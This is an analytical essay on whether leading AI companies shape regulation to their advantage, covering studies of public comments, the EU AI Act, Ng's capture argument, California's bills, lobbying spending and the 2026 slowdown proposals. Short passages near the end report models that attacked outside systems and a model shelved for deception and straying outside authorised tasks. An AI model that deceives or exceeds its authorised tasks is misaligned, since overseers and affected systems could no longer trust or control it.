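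Companies could also gain influence by supplying the evidence that regulators rely on. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the extreme form of this "information capture", in which well-resourced companies submit so much technical material that they control the decision. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. They began with 13,698 comments and removed mass-campaign copies and comments shorter than two pages.

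The study found little sign that companies were flooding regulators with evidence. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained more than twice as many, and those from trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

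Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Only 38 organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of these were civil society groups, compared with ten businesses. Tran and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". This contradicts their own figures, which show that 40% of the research works universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. Businesses did differ in that 64% of their citations to their own research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

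The paper's title refers to a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen the range of policy options, and "issue advocates", who narrow it. Tran and colleagues classify civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of evidence. This classification is too generous, because a campaign group can cite court cases, statistics and research papers in support of a single position, and the study did not record which positions the comments took.

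The result also does not rule out information capture by companies. The researchers excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its technical evidence. Companies can also make their case in meetings, congressional testimony and the media, and a company with good access to officials has less need to cite evidence in written comments. Many of the proposals had not led to any regulation, so the researchers could not test whether the evidence made a difference.

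### From submission to adopted text

Only student work appears to have followed submissions or lobbying through to the final AI Act. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared 326 position papers from the 2020 consultation with the adopted law. Lake used fixed rules to sort sentences into themes such as innovation, fundamental rights and oversight, then measured how closely each group's emphasis matched the Act's. Submissions about oversight and regulatory design matched the Act better than those about broad values or economic strategy. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", meaning EU lawmaking favours ideas that officials can turn into enforceable duties, whoever proposes them.

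This is a real alternative to capture, but the method is biased towards it. A law consists mostly of duties and procedures, so it will resemble submissions about duties and procedures regardless of who influenced it. Comparing themes also hides disagreement. A company that wants to assess its own models and a campaign group that wants outside auditors are both writing about oversight, and could match the Act equally well. Lake says the comparison does not show causation, and it can't cover the lobbying of 2023, which came after the submissions.

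*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, used process tracing, which reconstructs a sequence of decisions and checks rival explanations against it. Wang argues that EU legislators resisted the large American companies until June 2023 and gave way only after European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha became involved. In Wang's account, the start-ups succeeded because they had better access to their own governments, more credibility and values closer to the EU's. This supports the view that Big Tech was not the deciding factor. But Wang relied on public documents, lobbying records and press reports, which do not show what the governments would have done without the start-ups.

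Researchers have developed better tracing methods for American regulations on other subjects. The method in *DOCKET* (2026) distinguishes copied wording from a shared topic, which Lake's does not. The paper includes a sample of 1,000 pairs, each matching a public comment with a provision that an agency had changed or added. According to an AI model's classification, the final rule adopted wording from the comment that was absent from the proposal in 13.8% of the pairs. The agency addressed the concern in its own words in another 15.8% and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. Because the sample contained only provisions that had changed, these figures are not success rates for comments in general.

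Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched 70,075 comments on American environmental rules to the obligations that the agency kept, revised or dropped. Tran and colleagues say that this and similar computational studies found at best weak associations between commenters' requests and the final rules. They also cite older research that found businesses had disproportionate influence, so the literature does not settle what to expect for AI.

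Even copied wording has more than one explanation. Several groups may have sent the same text, or an official may have suggested it to them first. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) used text similarity to look for links between MEPs and lobby groups. It cautions that a match could result from influence, but that someone must still examine the texts and their context. Google's and Microsoft's matching requests on discrimination in the Code of Practice are stronger evidence than a match found by software, because their timing is known and the change was specific, but they need the same check.

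### What a causal study would need

The academic studies all find that business tends to want lighter rules. Their evidence includes submissions in Europe and America, news narratives and experts' fears. This favours the campaign groups' account of what companies want over Ng's, but the studies of submissions do not separate out the few leading developers that Ng's theory is about. The findings are also not fully independent, because Birhane and colleagues drew on both Corporate Europe Observatory's reports and the interviews by Wei and colleagues.

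To show that lobbying changed the rules, a researcher would need to list every side's demands before knowing which succeeded, then follow them through successive drafts. But companies choose where to lobby. Lobbying will look more effective than it is if they concentrate on provisions that legislators already want to drop, and less effective if they concentrate on provisions that legislators are determined to keep. The best evidence would therefore come from differences in access that the companies did not choose, such as a meeting cancelled for unrelated reasons.

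The Code of Practice offers the best opportunity to study industry influence, because it had several dated drafts and many participants. With access to their comments, a researcher could compare requests that only companies made with similar requests that other participants also supported, and ask the drafters why they accepted some and refused others. This could establish influence, but to establish capture, the researcher would also have to check whether the changes left the Code short of what the Act requires.

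## Whether warnings of extinction serve the leading companies

Andrew Ng's claim is about a few leading AI developers. They have said a great deal about extinction and lobbied on several American bills, so their statements can be compared with their lobbying.

### Ng's argument

Ng's October 2023 accusation is true only if fear of extinction leads legislators to require licences or similar rules, and those rules burden open-source and small developers more than large companies. Ng called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists", according to Business Insider.

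The point about costs is the most convincing. Applying for a licence takes roughly the same work whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand. Open-source developers also can't recall a published model or guarantee that nobody will strip out its safeguards, so a law requiring either would in effect ban open release.

Ng was also objecting to a real proposal. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. He added that the law should not hold back small companies or open-source projects, and OpenAI wrote the same month that less capable models should need no licences or audits. Most start-ups would therefore have been exempt, but Meta, which was publishing large models openly, might not have been.

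Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took Ng's side at a Senate forum that December. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, warned that licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit", and argued that open-source AI is safer because many people can inspect it. Inspection works for ordinary software, but a published model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. This "blackbox" problem remained unsolved, although Casado claimed that recent advances had solved it.

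The link between fear and legislation is weaker, partly by Ng's own account. Ng (2023) wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* that exaggerated risks create "cover for legislators", but also that talk of extinction tended to make senior American officials roll their eyes. He wrote that the Americans who wanted to restrict open source feared that foreign adversaries would use it. If Ng was right about them, warnings of extinction did little to bring about American rules. Ng thought the EU took extinction more seriously, but there the companies were asking for lighter duties on models.

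### Sincerity and motive

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, answered the claim of a Big Tech conspiracy by saying that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. When Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind denied seeking regulatory capture and said that it was important to discuss the regulation of superhuman AI early. Hinton's reply is better evidence because he gave up a position at a leading company, while Hassabis still ran one.

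The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in 2024 that most Big Tech chiefs play down the risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg tried in 2014 to persuade Elon Musk to stop warning about AI, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

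This counts against a conspiracy of Big Tech as a whole, but Ng's argument could hold even if only a few companies were involved. Altman's statements are a better test of it. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no market lead to protect then. By late 2023 he had one, and he was saying that he didn't expect everyone to go extinct. If he had been warning of extinction to protect OpenAI's position, his warnings should have grown stronger as that position became more valuable.

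Whether the risk is real depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them, so even proof of a selfish motive would not settle the question. A selfish motive is a good reason to give less weight to a chief executive's word, but it has no bearing on test results that others can check or on the views of researchers with no commercial interest. The accusers' word also deserves less weight, because they have interests of their own. Casado's firm invests in AI start-ups, LeCun's employer was publishing open models, and Ng now sits on Amazon's board, as his own newsletter disclosed in the article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

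### Distraction from present harms

Corporate Europe Observatory charges that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, a claim that does not depend on Ng's argument. Casado made the same charge, using cybersecurity and consumer data as his examples, so it isn't only an argument for stricter regulation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained much more worried about immediate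 harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislators, because a survey participant can express concern about ten risks at once, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one has a month less for the others. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of summits and meetings. In the EU's Code of Practice, discrimination was downgraded while loss of control stayed mandatory, which is closer to what the critics fear. A proper test would track how legislators divide their time and whether bills on present harms stall when extinction is in the news.

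### Safety techniques and existing law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) focus more on what companies build than on what they say. The paper borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing law and changing future law.

Their examples of avoidance are mostly privacy techniques. If a company encrypts messages so that even it cannot read them, it cannot give their contents to authorities who demand them. Training on synthetic data can help a company avoid rules on consent. Google told the EU that privacy techniques would make it harder to show that its training data met the draft AI Act's requirements.

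Companies can use safety research to influence future law. When they design the tests for dangerous capabilities, they become the technical authorities on danger, and governments may settle for voluntary commitments based on those tests. Companies can also argue for waiting because the tests are immature. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

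Yew and Judge show how a technique can serve a company's legal interests, but this does not establish that it did so in a given case. They also do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Encryption, for example, protects users from the company and also protects the company from subpoenas. Their list of techniques that influence future law includes open-source releases, which companies can use to seek exemptions. Their argument suggests that such exemptions could result from capture, whereas Ng regards the rules on open source as the product of capture.

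### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in 2024, was the first serious American test of whether the companies wanted binding rules. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits, and the state could have sued over serious harm.

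If Ng's theory were right, the leading companies should have welcomed California's SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but this fell well short of campaigning for it. Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, supported the bill. Ng and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it as a threat to open source. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it ignored smaller models that could be just as dangerous.

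Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires developers above the same computing threshold to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and its heavier duties apply only to those with revenue over $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with California's rules. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

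OpenAI's record fits the campaign groups' account best. Altman asked for licences in 2023, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Henshall (2024) described this pattern in TIME magazine, with companies sounding cooperative in public but asking for permissive or voluntary rules in private. Anthropic's record is different, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes another disagreement, over a Massachusetts proposal to have independent evaluators assess large developers' models every four months.

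### Money in Washington

Lobbying on AI in Washington has grown quickly. Lobbyists there received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). A Public Citizen study found that more than one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI (Moore, *AI Boom on K Street*, 2026).

The companies that spend the most on lobbying are not the ones best known for warning of extinction. Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Amazon $17.9 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.4 million. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta spent another $6 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending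 amid AI policy fights* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* puts the first-half totals at $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, which together are less than half of Meta's.

These totals cover every subject on which a company lobbies. Meta's include lobbying on child safety and energy, and Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The totals show which companies can afford access to officials but not what their lobbyists asked for.

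Election spending is easier to interpret because the campaign funds have declared positions. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but it is hard to see why he would fund opponents of regulation if OpenAI planned to use it to protect itself from competitors.

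### The slowdown proposals of 2026

The dispute changed in September 2026, when Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked outside systems that summer. It proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

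On 30 November Amodei followed with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on using new models to build their successors, and control over the general pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported that the limit on using new models would be a wait of 60 to 90 days. That headline includes Microsoft, so Lovely's observation about Big Tech chiefs, accurate in 2024, is now partly out of date.

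David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. He had already told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that companies should slow down voluntarily if they are worried, and that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval regime. Liability would avoid the barrier to entry that a licence creates, but it works mainly by making companies pay after harm has occurred, so it is little use against a catastrophe whose damages they could not pay.

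Other conservatives were also unimpressed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that big business did not need to capture these rules because it had created them. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

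Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives the most careful version of the criticism. He believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is ahead of its competitors and would like the government to mandate what it already does. He also doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent, because if they earned a fraction of what Anthropic's engineers earn, they would end up applying for jobs there. Bank supervisors, he says, are effective because the law places them in banks. Amodei's November plan partly answers this by asking for legislation, but that alone doesn't solve the pay problem.

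A leaked draft bill lets readers compare Anthropic's public and private positions. In June 2026, Amodei called for an approach modelled on aviation safety in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In October, Politico published the draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) describe its terms.

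| Issue | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The government, in light of an outside assessment | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department makes its case |
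| State laws on frontier AI | Presented as laws that Anthropic helped to pass | Overridden |

The draft would have required Anthropic to undergo regular outside evaluations, and evaluators to report catastrophic dangers within 72 hours. That counts against the idea that companies support regulation only in public. But the private draft was weaker than the public essay on the points that would constrain the company most. Hashim argues that the draft might even have made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it barred states from stopping one.

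Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, since the Trump administration had already been in conflict with it and Amodei's essay had asked for protection against political favouritism. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the language on state law would be revised and that the draft left out some things the company wanted, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz objects that by circulating a bill, a company is telling Congress what it would accept.

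### Whom the rules would bind

Sacks objected that the same draft would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, because it treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The threshold affects how heavily testing costs fall on smaller companies. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Reaching 10^25 operations would therefore take roughly 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that. If the required testing cost $5 million per model, it would add 36% to the start-up's training bill but only 0.4% to that of a leader using a hundred times as much computing power. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the cheapest covered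 run would cost $140 million, and testing would add less than 4% to that.

Sacks therefore has a point about the number, at least if the threshold applied on its own. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, from 12 developers, and cheaper chips bring more companies above the threshold each year. A higher threshold that rises over time, or a revenue test like California's, would largely fix the problem and keep the rules in place.

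The proposed wait would delay the companies with the strongest models while developers further behind kept working, so it is a poor way to keep out newcomers. A general limit on the pace of progress could still help whichever company is ahead when it begins, and mandatory embedded evaluators would add little burden for Anthropic, which already has them. Both would be advantages mainly over OpenAI, Google and other large rivals, so they are closer to Karpf's criticism than to Ng's.

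### Costly acts

A company's actions are better evidence of sincerity than its essays if they involve a sacrifice that a purely commercial company would not make. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI lost sales and gave its competitors time. But the reported faults included deception and straying outside authorised tasks, which customers don't want either. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision shows that OpenAI takes some safety failures seriously enough to hold back a product, but it would have had commercial reasons to do so even if nobody there believed the warnings of extinction.

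Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news. Investors apparently did not see the measures as much of a sacrifice. The six-week delay is the more substantial measure, because a company in a close race cannot easily recover lost training time. It is also voluntary, and Anthropic would lose that time whether or not Congress imposed anything on its competitors.
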